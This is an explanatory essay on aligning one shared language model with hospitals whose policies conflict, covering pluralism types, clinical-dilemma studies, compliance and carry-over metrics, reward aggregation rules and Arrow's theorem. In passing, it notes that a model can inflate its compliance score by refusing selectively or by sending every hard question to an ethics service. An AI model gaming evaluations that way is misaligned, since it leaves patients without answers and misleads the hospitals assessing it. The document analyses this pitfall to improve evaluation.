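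A model's answers to questions about values are a poor guide to its decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire about personal values with their choices in 3,000 realistic dilemmas. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and not much higher, 0.41, for the human participants. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found across 4,941 scenarios that models' dialogue often failed to match their expressed values, even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

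Neither study involved hospital policies, but Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, found a similar gap when they compared models with an organisation. They inferred how much weight a German bank had given each fact about an applicant in its past credit decisions, then did the same for five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, but in their actual decisions the models relied on it less than the bank had. A hospital that checked only its model's explanations could similarly misjudge which considerations determine the answers.

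### Three forms of pluralism

Researchers call a model "pluralistic" if it can represent more than one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Designers can exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety.

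At hospital B, an Overton answer to the patient's question would explain that some hospitals provide assisted dying, others refuse to, and thoughtful people support each policy. That answer discusses the issue well but doesn't tell the patient what B will do. If it also lists "request an assisted death on this ward" as an option, it is false at B, which doesn't offer this. The model could leave that option out at B and include it at A, but only if it were told which hospital the question came from.

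Adding more views can make the problem worse. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend measuring both coverage (the share of supported views that the model includes) and validity (the share of included views that people support). A model can raise its coverage by listing every view. Even a list with perfect coverage and validity for the general public could contain an option that B forbids.

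**Steerable pluralism** means adopting a particular perspective on request. The model receives a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a value, a philosophy, a group's outlook or a hospital's standard, and its answer must follow from $a$. Weller and Barkett argue that this form of pluralism naturally suits organisations, because they deploy models to make decisions that must follow their own policies. Steerable pluralism fits the assisted-dying case well, since the answer can change with the hospital.

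However, the attribute has to be specific. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotyping. For example, "You are at a Catholic hospital" is too broad because it does not specify the hospital's rule on referral.

A model can also react to an instruction without following it faithfully. Suppose a model is told that it is at a hospital that forbids assisted dying. It stops offering assisted death, but it also starts discouraging patients from refusing a ventilator, which the hospital allows. The model has then followed a stereotype of such hospitals instead of this hospital's rules. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the steered answers with independent evidence about the intended perspective, and checking that answers stay the same on questions where the groups do not differ.

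**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 70% of people would choose one answer and 30% another, the model should produce them in those proportions. This is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but it fails for a hospital that forbids an act, because the model would still endorse the act as often as the population does.

Suppose that 70% of the patients who ask about assisted dying are at A and 30% are at B. A site-blind model, which does not know which hospital is asking, matches these percentages by giving A's answer 70% of the time at both hospitals. It is then right for 70% of A's patients and 30% of B's, so overall it is right

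$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58,$$

or 58% of the time. A model that always gave A's answer would be right 70% of the time overall, though never at B. Matching the percentages is therefore less accurate than ignoring B, and it still misleads 70% of B's patients. Two patients at B could also ask the same question on the same day and hear opposite policies.

Using B's own staff as the population doesn't solve this. If 40% of them personally supported assisted dying, a model that matched their views would offer it in 40% of its answers, even though B never allows it. Matching the answers that B's policy permits would work, and Wu and Bodhwani note that a concentrated distribution can be entirely appropriate. But this is steering, because the model would have to know that it was at B and follow B's policy.

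A model can also match the overall split while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model simulating them reverses the two figures. The overall share is 50% for both the people and the model, yet the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group. With a ban, a model could be wrong every time. If A and B had equally many patients, a model that gave B's answer at A and A's answer at B would still match the overall split perfectly.

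Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A few hospital standards call for random selection, such as the ventilator policies that included a lottery. Even these hospitals would presumably want a documented draw among eligible patients, not a recommendation that changes when someone asks the model again.

### How models decide clinical dilemmas

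*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of discussing and deciding in medicine. They built ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with a choice between two incompatible recommendations. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, and the choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to give comfort care.

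Each recommendation has tags for four principles widely used in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Each tag records whether the recommendation promotes the principle, violates it or is neutral. The researchers rejected any case in which one recommendation had only advantages and the other only drawbacks. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, using published dilemmas as inspiration. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

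Twenty-five US physicians chose between the two recommendations in every case without seeing the tags. They often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. Twelve models that were current in January 2026 were told to act as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Each model answered every case ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary.

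A model's answers to the same case hardly varied. Chandak and colleagues measured variation by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median case had an entropy of 0, while the median among the physicians was 0.855. The models' answers did not vary noticeably more on the cases that divided the physicians most. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options.

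Yet the models' explanations usually covered both sides. Another language model labeled the principles each explanation discussed, and on average the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant ones, with the two sides of each dilemma counting equally. This figure is approximate, because two reviewers accepted about 86% of the sentence labels they checked and did not look for missing labels. A patient could therefore read a balanced discussion and still get the same recommendation every time.

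Chandak and colleagues regard this consistency as a failure of distributional pluralism and warn that a single widely used model could replace the variety of views among physicians. Consistency helps a hospital with a firm rule, but only if the model's answer follows that rule. The risk for a federation is that a site-blind model would give every hospital the same recommendation, with an explanation that appears to take each hospital's position into account.

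Rewording the cases changed few answers. For three models, the researchers reworded the phrases that carried the ethical content, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when they repeated the original case. When they reversed the content of those phrases, for example by changing which treatment a patient prefers, 23% of answers differed, so the models were responding to more than wording. The remaining 77% stayed the same. Other facts in a case may sometimes justify that, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume that changing one ethically important fact will change the recommendation.

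### Inferring values from choices

ValuePrism also estimates how much weight each decision-maker gives to the four principles. For each case, the researchers score a tag as +1 for "promotes", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "violates". They then subtract the second recommendation's score from the first's to get a difference $\Delta$ for each principle. If $p$ is the share of times that a decision-maker picks the first recommendation, the model of its choices is

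$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J,$$

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. A statistical fit finds the four weights $w$ that best predict the choices in all 50 cases. To make the weights easier to compare, the researchers convert them to shares that add up to 1:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}, \qquad T = 0.262.$$

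They chose the value of $T$ by simulating decision-makers with known priorities and checking which value recovered those priorities best.

One case asks whether to hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency. The tags for the hold are +1 for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and −1 for autonomy and justice. If the alternative has the opposite tags, then $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_N$ are +2, while $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_J$ are −2.

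The published shares determine the weights up to a constant, since $w_v = T\ln\pi_v + c$. Here the constant cancels, because two differences are +2 and two are −2. The formula becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2T\,\ln\frac{\pi_B\,\pi_N}{\pi_A\,\pi_J}.$$

For GPT-5.2, the right-hand side is 0.524 × ln[(0.676 × 0.121) / (0.061 × 0.142)], or about 1.18, which corresponds to a 76% chance of choosing the hold. The table compares this with two other decision-makers under the same assumption.

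| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Predicted chance of choosing the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 76% |
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 46% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 26% |

These predictions show how far the four weights alone favour the hold. They do not mean that GPT-5.2 would recommend the hold in 76% of attempts, since it usually gives the same answer every time. If the weights fully explained such consistent answers, the predictions would be close to 0% or 100%, so other details of the cases must also affect the model's choices.

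The shares also make differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but the underlying weights differ by only 0.63. If an option gains one point on beneficence and loses one on autonomy, the odds that the model chooses it rise by a factor of about 1.9.

Even with that caution, the results on autonomy are worrying. Four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave it a weight of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians. The distance between each of these models' overall profiles and the pooled profile was also greater than 95% of the distances between individual physicians and their colleagues. The other eight models were within the physicians' range, but all 12 gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. A hospital that gives great weight to patients' wishes would probably have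 to change any of these models before using it.

A model's profile can change with a new version. In July 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's and just within the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

The estimates also depend on how the cases are tagged, and physicians disagree about the tags. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option involved a principle. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same full ranking. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest away. The evidence that these models differ from the physicians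 is therefore stronger than the evidence about how any one model ranks the principles.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through US academic medical centres, so their average is not a standard for medicine in general. More importantly for a federation, they answered as individuals. The premature-baby case specifies that hospital policy and state law permit either course, and the drafting criteria required both options in every case to be legally defensible. ValuePrism therefore measures how models choose when the rules allow either option, and cannot show whether a model would obey a hospital that had ruled one out.

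### Compliance rate and carry-over

To test that, each hospital needs its own test cases and its own list of acceptable answers. Let $X_h$ be the test cases of hospital $h$, let $S_h(x)$ be the set of answers it accepts for case $x$, and let $y_h(x)$ be the model's answer when someone asks at that hospital. The **compliance rate** is the share of the hospital's test cases in which the answer is acceptable:

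$$C_h = \frac{\#\{x \in X_h : y_h(x) \in S_h(x)\}}{\#X_h}.$$

If the model answers each case several times, the rate is the share of all those answers that are acceptable.

An acceptable answer usually has to satisfy several rules at once. At St. Boniface, a full answer about assisted dying would mention palliative care, the need for a transfer and what happens if the patient is too frail to move. Models often fail at such combinations. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on requests to 30 simulated organisations and listed what each answer should provide and avoid. The models made errors on 33.1% of the requests that involved several policies. A hospital that tested one rule at a time could miss these errors.

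Under the definition above, a refusal counts as a failure unless the hospital has listed it as acceptable. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), which presents a method for testing models against written policies, points out that its compliance score leaves out refusals, so a model can raise its score by refusing selectively. Compliance scores also depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer changed the language model that judged the answers, one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Hospitals can therefore compare compliance rates only if they use the same judge, or judges that they have checked against each other.

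As with the ventilator guidelines, a high overall compliance rate can hide failures in the cases where hospitals disagree. Suppose hospital B has 100 test cases, and 20 of them are conflict cases with hospital A, meaning that no answer is acceptable at both. If the model gives acceptable answers in all 80 of the other cases and in 5 of the conflict cases, its compliance rate is 85% overall but only 25% on the conflict cases.

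**Carry-over** measures how many of those failures come out as the other hospital's policy. Let $D_{gh}$ be the test cases at hospital $h$ that are conflict cases with hospital $g$. The carry-over from $g$ to $h$ is

$$K_{g \to h} = \frac{\#\{x \in D_{gh} : y_h(x) \in S_g(x)\}}{\#D_{gh}}.$$

If 12 of the 15 failures at B are answers that A would accept, and the other three are vague replies that neither hospital would accept, the carry-over from A to B is 12 of the 20 conflict cases, or 60%. This doesn't prove that A's data caused the errors, because the starting model may already have tended to follow A's policy. Training the same model without A's data and testing it at B would help separate these explanations. If A's policy still appeared in 55% of the conflict cases, joint training would account for only five percentage points of the carry-over.

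Under these definitions, a site-blind model cannot serve both hospitals because it gives the same answer at A and at B. On a shared set of conflict cases, every answer that complies at A counts as carry-over at B, so the two compliance rates can't add up to more than 100%, however good the training is. To do better, the model must receive something that differs between the hospitals, such as a private adapter or a statement of local rules.

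A shared model reflects a hospital's standard if it meets three conditions, with the limits fixed before testing:

1. Its compliance rate over all of the hospital's test cases is at least $c$.
2. Its compliance rate on the conflict cases alone is also at least $c$.
3. Its carry-over from each other hospital is at most $k$.

For example, with two hospitals, $c$ = 95% and $k$ = 1%, the model could fail in up to 5% of conflict cases but state the other hospital's policy in no more than 1%. The limit on carry-over is stricter because a vague answer may prompt a patient to ask a nurse, while a clear account of another hospital's policy gives the patient no reason to doubt it. The model must meet the conditions at each hospital separately, since an average could hide failures at B behind good results at A.

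## One set of answers for all hospitals

A site-blind model gives every hospital the same answer, so when their standards conflict, it must violate at least one hospital's standard, however it was trained. Hospitals can sometimes agree on a compromise answer. When they can't, the server's rule for combining their preferences determines whose standard the model follows.

### The limit for a site-blind model

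Suppose patients at two hospitals ask the same question $x$. A language model can answer differently each time, so let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that it gives answer $y$. For a site-blind model, these probabilities are the same at both hospitals. The compliance rate of hospital $h$ on this question is the probability of an answer in $S_h(x)$, the set that $h$ accepts:

$$C_h(x) = \sum_{y \in S_h(x)} \pi(y \mid x).$$

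If the two sets do not overlap, no answer counts towards both rates. Adding the rates therefore adds the probabilities of different answers, which cannot total more than 1:

$$C_A(x) + C_B(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, S_A(x)\, \cup\, S_B(x)} \pi(y \mid x) \le 1.$$

A model that always gives A's answer scores 100% at A and 0% at B, and one that picks one of the two answers by coin toss scores 50% at each. The proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so more data, a larger model or a better aggregation rule cannot raise the limit.

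With $n$ hospitals, an answer counts once for each hospital that accepts it. If $m$ is the largest number of hospitals that accept any single answer, then

$$\sum_{h=1}^{n} C_h(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\#\{h : y \in S_h(x)\} \le m,$$

and the average compliance rate is at most $m/n$. For ten hospitals with no acceptable answers in common, that is 10%. Partial overlap helps. Suppose that each pair among three hospitals shares an acceptable answer, but no answer suits all three. A model that picks at random among the three shared answers then complies two-thirds of the time at every hospital, which is the best possible average.

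A federation might prefer a weighted average, for example by number of patients. If the weights $w_h$ add up to 1, the same argument gives

$$\sum_h w_h\, C_h(x) \le \max_y \sum_{h\,:\,y \in S_h(x)} w_h.$$

The model reaches this limit by always giving the answer supported by the hospitals with the most total weight. Its weighted average can therefore be high even if it fails completely at a small hospital.

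These limits apply only to conflict cases, so a site-blind model can still comply at a high rate overall. But on conflict cases it cannot exceed 50% compliance at both hospitals, so it fails the conditions set out earlier if they require a higher rate. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves a related result for rewards. A model trained on a single reward falls short of what a group's own model would achieve, and the minimum shortfall depends on how much the groups differ.

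### An answer that every hospital accepts

There are two ways around the limit. The model can receive information about the site, which lets its answers differ between hospitals, so the proof no longer applies. Or the hospitals can find an answer they all accept.

For the question about assisted dying, that answer might be that the practice is legal, that hospitals differ in whether they provide it, and that the clinical ethics service at the patient's hospital can discuss what is possible there. This service advises patients, families and staff on difficult decisions, and the assistant could offer to call it. The answer doesn't direct the patient to a willing physician, so even a hospital with a strict rule on referral might accept it.

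The compromise is less useful than a direct answer. The patient at Hospital A who wanted to know how to request an assessment has to wait for someone else to explain the hospital's policy, and very ill patients may not have much time. The compromise can also leave out something a hospital requires, such as St. Boniface's warning that a patient too frail to be moved cannot have an assisted death. In an emergency, there may be no compromise. If a patient's heart has stopped and two hospitals disagree about whether an old decision against resuscitation still applies, waiting for the ethics service means not resuscitating.

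We can see the drawbacks of a compromise by adding a third hospital, C, which provides assisted dying a little more cautiously than A does. Each hospital scores every answer from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed: explain how to request an assessment | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Decline: say that the hospital does not provide it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Explain and refer: describe the options and call the ethics service | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

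If each hospital accepts any answer that it scores at 0.5 or more, "explain and refer" is acceptable everywhere and this is not a conflict case. If they all require 0.6, only A accepts it, and no answer suits all three. Whether the hospitals conflict therefore depends partly on how much they demand of a compromise. (Whether they ought to accept one is a moral question, which this arithmetic does not settle.)

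"Explain and refer" has an average reward of 0.55. A model that received the hospital's identity with each question could give each hospital its preferred answer, for an average of 0.97, so the compromise loses about 43% of the achievable reward. It could also inflate compliance rates, since a model could send every difficult question to the ethics service, including questions that the hospital's policy already settles. A federation should therefore report how often the model gives this answer alongside its compliance rates.

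### Rules for combining rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, so the server has to combine the hospitals' scores. It could take their average, their minimum or their maximum. A rule that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 covers all three. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and a number $\alpha$ that the designer chooses, the combined reward is

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right).$$

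As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the result approaches the average. Large negative values bring it close to the minimum, and large positive values bring it close to the maximum. With $\alpha = -5$, the combined reward for "proceed" is

$$-\frac{1}{5}\log\left(\frac{e^{-5} + e^{0} + e^{-4.5}}{3}\right) \approx 0.216.$$

The middle term is 1 because B's reward is 0. The terms for A and C are about 0.01 each, so B's dissatisfaction almost entirely determines the result.

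| Rule | Proceed | Decline | Explain and refer | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.550 | Proceed |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Explain and refer |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Tie between proceed and decline |
| Alpha rule, α = −5 | 0.216 | 0.124 | 0.546 | Explain and refer |

Taking the average selects "proceed" because A and C together gain more than B loses. Taking the minimum protects the least satisfied hospital but leaves the other two somewhat less satisfied. Taking the maximum can select an answer that only one hospital strongly favours, so it is a poor rule for conflict cases. Under the alpha rule, the choice changes from "proceed" to "explain and refer" when $\alpha$ falls below about −0.8. The hospitals' data cannot determine the right value of $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ represents how much A and C should give up for B's sake.

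A server that pools everyone's preference pairs also applies a rule for combining them, even if nobody chose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference training in general. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify the rule for standard reward models. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, training ranks the answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours broadly tolerable answers over divisive ones, and critics of the Borda rule complain that it rewards blandness.

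Under the Borda rule, adding rewordings of one answer can also change which answer wins, a weakness that matters for text. In the rule's voting form, with three options, each voter gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. "Proceed" then gets four points from the three hospitals, "explain and refer" gets three and "decline" gets two. Suppose the training data instead contain three wordings of "explain and refer", which all the hospitals rank in the same order. With five options, a first place is worth four points. "Proceed" gets eight points, but the best wording of "explain and refer" gets nine and wins, although no hospital has changed how it ranks the three original options.

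Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Someone still has to define resemblance, and small differences can matter here. For example, the Catholic directives treat "we can transfer you" and "we can refer you" differently, though the sentences are almost the same.

Pooled training can fail even where the hospitals agree. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when a reward model has too few parameters to score each answer independently, it can rank an answer above one that every evaluator prefers. A federation should therefore also test whether the model meets the requirements that all its hospitals share.

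Designers can choose a different implicit voting rule by changing the training loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that correspond to several classical voting rules and identifies which desirable properties each one has. This makes the choice of rule explicit, but every site-blind model trained this way is still subject to the limit on conflict cases.

### Weights that depend on size

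In federated averaging, hospitals with more examples get more weight. Applying the same weights to rewards can change the answer. Suppose B has a share $b$ of the data while A and C divide the rest equally. The weighted averages are then:

- Proceed: $0.95(1-b)$
- Decline: $0.05 + 0.95b$
- Explain and refer: $0.575 - 0.075b$

"Proceed" wins when B has less than about 43% of the data, "explain and refer" wins between 43% and 51%, and "decline" wins above that. The compromise therefore wins only when the two sides have nearly equal amounts of data. Otherwise the model follows the side with more data, even though no hospital's standard has changed.

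The amount of data a hospital has depends on its size, its specialties and how it keeps records. Weighting hospitals by how much data they have makes sense when they are all estimating the same thing, but having more examples of hospital A's policy on assisted dying doesn't make that policy more correct.

Giving each hospital one vote isn't neutral either, because a chain of ten hospitals with one policy would get ten votes. In a national federation, US Catholic hospitals would have about a tenth of the votes if each hospital had one, and perhaps a seventh if votes were weighted by patients. With rewards like those in the example, an average would override their standard in both cases. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that democratic voting normally treats all voters alike, but that AI developers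 might have reasons to give some evaluators more weight, such as the evaluators' experience. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply.

### Adaptive weights

The most developed federated method for balancing groups adjusts their weights during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, give more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. With hospitals as the groups, one round works as follows:

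1. The server's model writes answers and sends them to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital scores the answers locally and returns only the scores.
3. The server combines the scores, using weights based on past rounds, and trains the model on the result.
4. The server updates each hospital's past score $h_g$, which becomes 80% of the old value plus 20% of the hospital's latest average reward.

The weight of hospital $g$ is

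$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1,$$

and the combined reward for an answer is

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right).$$

When the hospitals' rewards are already almost equal, the server uses the plain average instead.

Suppose the past scores are 0.8 at A, 0.7 at C and 0.2 at B. The exponents $(1-h_g)/T$ are then 2, 3 and 8, which give weights of 0.0025 for A, 0.0067 for C and 0.9909 for B. The combined rewards are 0.003 for "proceed", 0.195 for "explain and refer" and 0.448 for "decline", so the choice changes to B's answer. The minimum rule produced a compromise that accommodated B, but APPA favors B even more, with an answer that A scores at 0.0 and C at 0.1.

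This choice may not last. Suppose this is the only question, and the model switches completely to declining for two rounds. The past scores become 0.51 at A, 0.49 at B and 0.48 at C. The weights are then close to equal, and the rule favours "proceed" again. Srewa and colleagues describe this behaviour as self-correcting. It makes sense for groups that take turns over many questions, but patients who ask about assisted dying need the same answer from one version of the model to the next. Real training changes a model more gradually, so the model might settle on a mixture of answers instead of swinging between them, and two patients at the same hospital could then be told opposite policies.

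In a full training run, the opposite problem is more likely because the past score averages over all questions. Suppose 98 of every 100 questions are uncontroversial, and every hospital scores the model's answers to them at 0.95. On the other two, B scores the answers at 0 while A and C still score them at 0.95. B's past score is then 0.931 and the others' is 0.95, so B's weight is only about 1.2 times theirs, and the rule still chooses "proceed". A hospital can therefore lose every conflict case without gaining much influence, as long as it scores the model's other answers highly. Keeping a separate past score for conflict cases would fix this, but someone would first have to identify those cases.

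### Tests on opinion surveys

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki have published three studies of federated preference training, and the two later ones test adaptive weights. All three use opinion surveys instead of hospital policies. A typical survey question is whether Germany has too much or too little influence in the European Union.

The studies rely on a small model from *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025). Given a few of a group's past answers, it predicts what share of the group would choose each option on a new question. The researchers trained it on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys by federated averaging, weighted by the size of each group's dataset. They used 60% of the groups for training and the rest for testing. On the unseen groups, the federated version scored about 4% higher than a version trained on all the data in one place, and its scores were about as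 even across groups. The federated version converged after 634 rounds, each with six local passes, and the centralized version after 1,180 passes through the pooled data. The researchers describe this as 46% faster, but a round and a pass don't measure the same amount of computing.

The sample answers give the predictor some information about the group, so it can learn that two groups would answer the same question differently. The language models in the two later studies do not get this information. Their prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose without naming the group, so they have to find one answer for all groups.

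Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the average, minimum, maximum and adaptive rules. They used Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and 2,554 Pew questions, with each country as a participant. In one task the model estimated the share of people who would choose each option. In the other it ranked the options by popularity. In one version of the ranking task, each country's reward was a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for placing the most popular options correctly. On this score, the adaptive rule averaged 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the plain average. In the results table, the worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under the plain average, although Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule did best for that country.

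The broader APPA study adds OpinionQA, a survey dataset whose groups are parts of the US population, such as Republicans, Protestants or people with high incomes. It tests three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the ranking score of the worst-served group.

| Model and survey | Original model | Average | Minimum | APPA | APPA's gain over average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, countries | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 28% |
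| Llama 3B, countries | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 17% |
| Qwen 0.6B, countries | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B, US groups | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 2% |
| Llama 3B, US groups | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 6% |
| Qwen 0.6B, US groups | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 10% |

APPA beat averaging in all six comparisons, so adaptive weighting seems to help the worst-served group. But the widely quoted gain of "up to 28%" is relative to averaging, in a case where averaging left that group worse off than the original model did. APPA's gain over the original model in that case was 6%. The simpler minimum rule beat APPA in two of the six cases.

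The surveys also test only mild conflict. On the task of estimating shares, Gemma trained with APPA scored 0.861 on average across countries and 0.843 for the lowest-scoring country, so a single set of estimates suited every country about equally well. This is possible because people within each country disagree, and the countries' overall patterns of opinion overlap. Two hospitals with opposite policies have no such overlap. In the earlier comparison, Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may be relatively favourable to agreement, and suggest testing domains with sharper conflicts. The models are also very small by current standards, and the targets for every group were the predictor's estimates, not the survey results.

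### What a fairness index measures

All three studies report a fairness index, which measures how evenly the model serves the groups. For one question, let $\mu$ be the average of the groups' rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the average. The index is

$$FI = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

The two later studies average this over questions, while PluralLLM applies it to the groups' overall scores. An index of 1 means all the groups have the same score, but that score can be low, since halving every group's reward leaves $\sigma/\mu$ unchanged.

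Suppose the model in the three-hospital example gives a vague, useless answer that earns a reward of 0.1 from each hospital. The fairness index is 1. If the model instead gave each hospital its favourite answer, the rewards would be the best possible, at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, but the index would be slightly lower, at 0.998.

This also happens in the published results. In some runs of their comparison of aggregation rules, Srewa and colleagues used a reward of 1 if the model ranked all the options exactly as a country would, and 0 otherwise. In the task of estimating shares, the fairness index on this measure was 1.00 under all four rules, and the worst-served country's score was about 0.28. The model served every country equally, but it got the full ranking wrong about 72% of the time.

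During training, APPA uses the plain average whenever the index reaches 0.99, because it treats the hospitals as fairly served at that point. In the example, "explain and refer" has an index of 0.995. If every answer in a training batch were "explain and refer", the server would return to the average, which favours "proceed".

Scores based on estimated shares can mislead in a similar way. Suppose A's policy puts 100% on "proceed" and B's puts 100% on "decline", and the model estimates 50% for each. One of APPA's measures is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The model would score 0.69 for both hospitals, with a perfect fairness index. But if it answered patients in those proportions, it would contradict each hospital's policy half the time. A federation should first check each hospital's compliance rate on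 conflict cases, and use a fairness index only to compare models that already meet the required rate.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Some researchers have argued that no satisfactory rule for combining preferences can exist. They appeal to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which founded modern social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

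- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** the collective ranking is complete and consistent, so it never puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
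- **Non-dictatorship:** no individual's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule has all five properties. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to training on human feedback and concludes that any rule with the other four must give all authority to a single person.

That states the theorem correctly, but it is weaker as an objection to shared models, because designers can give up one of the theorem's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a rule has to relax independence, so that other options can affect the choice between two answers. Many rules do this, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots. A federation therefore has to choose a rule and justify it, but the theorem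 doesn't make every choice arbitrary.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) adds that training on feedback differs from an election, because evaluators see only a few of the possible answers and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. The paper warns against concluding that public input into AI is unworkable, since which properties a method of combining preferences needs depends on the decision. For hospitals, independence seems worth keeping where possible, because whether the model offers assisted dying should not depend on the number of paraphrases in the data.

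A shared model fails hospital B because it gives every hospital the same answer, however well the group chose that answer. Arrow's theorem doesn't explain this failure. The three hospitals' rankings fit on a line from "proceed" through "explain and refer" to "decline", and each hospital ranks answers lower the further they are from its favourite. In such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions. Here the majority chooses "proceed", and patients at B still get the wrong answer. This limit on compliance holds even with two hospitals and two answers, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply.

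Following the ranking of one hospital picked at random, a method called "random dictatorship", doesn't remove the problem either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a single set of model parameters can reproduce the expected effects of such a lottery. But if three hospitals have an equal chance to decide, patients at B would hear two times in three that their hospital provides assisted dying.

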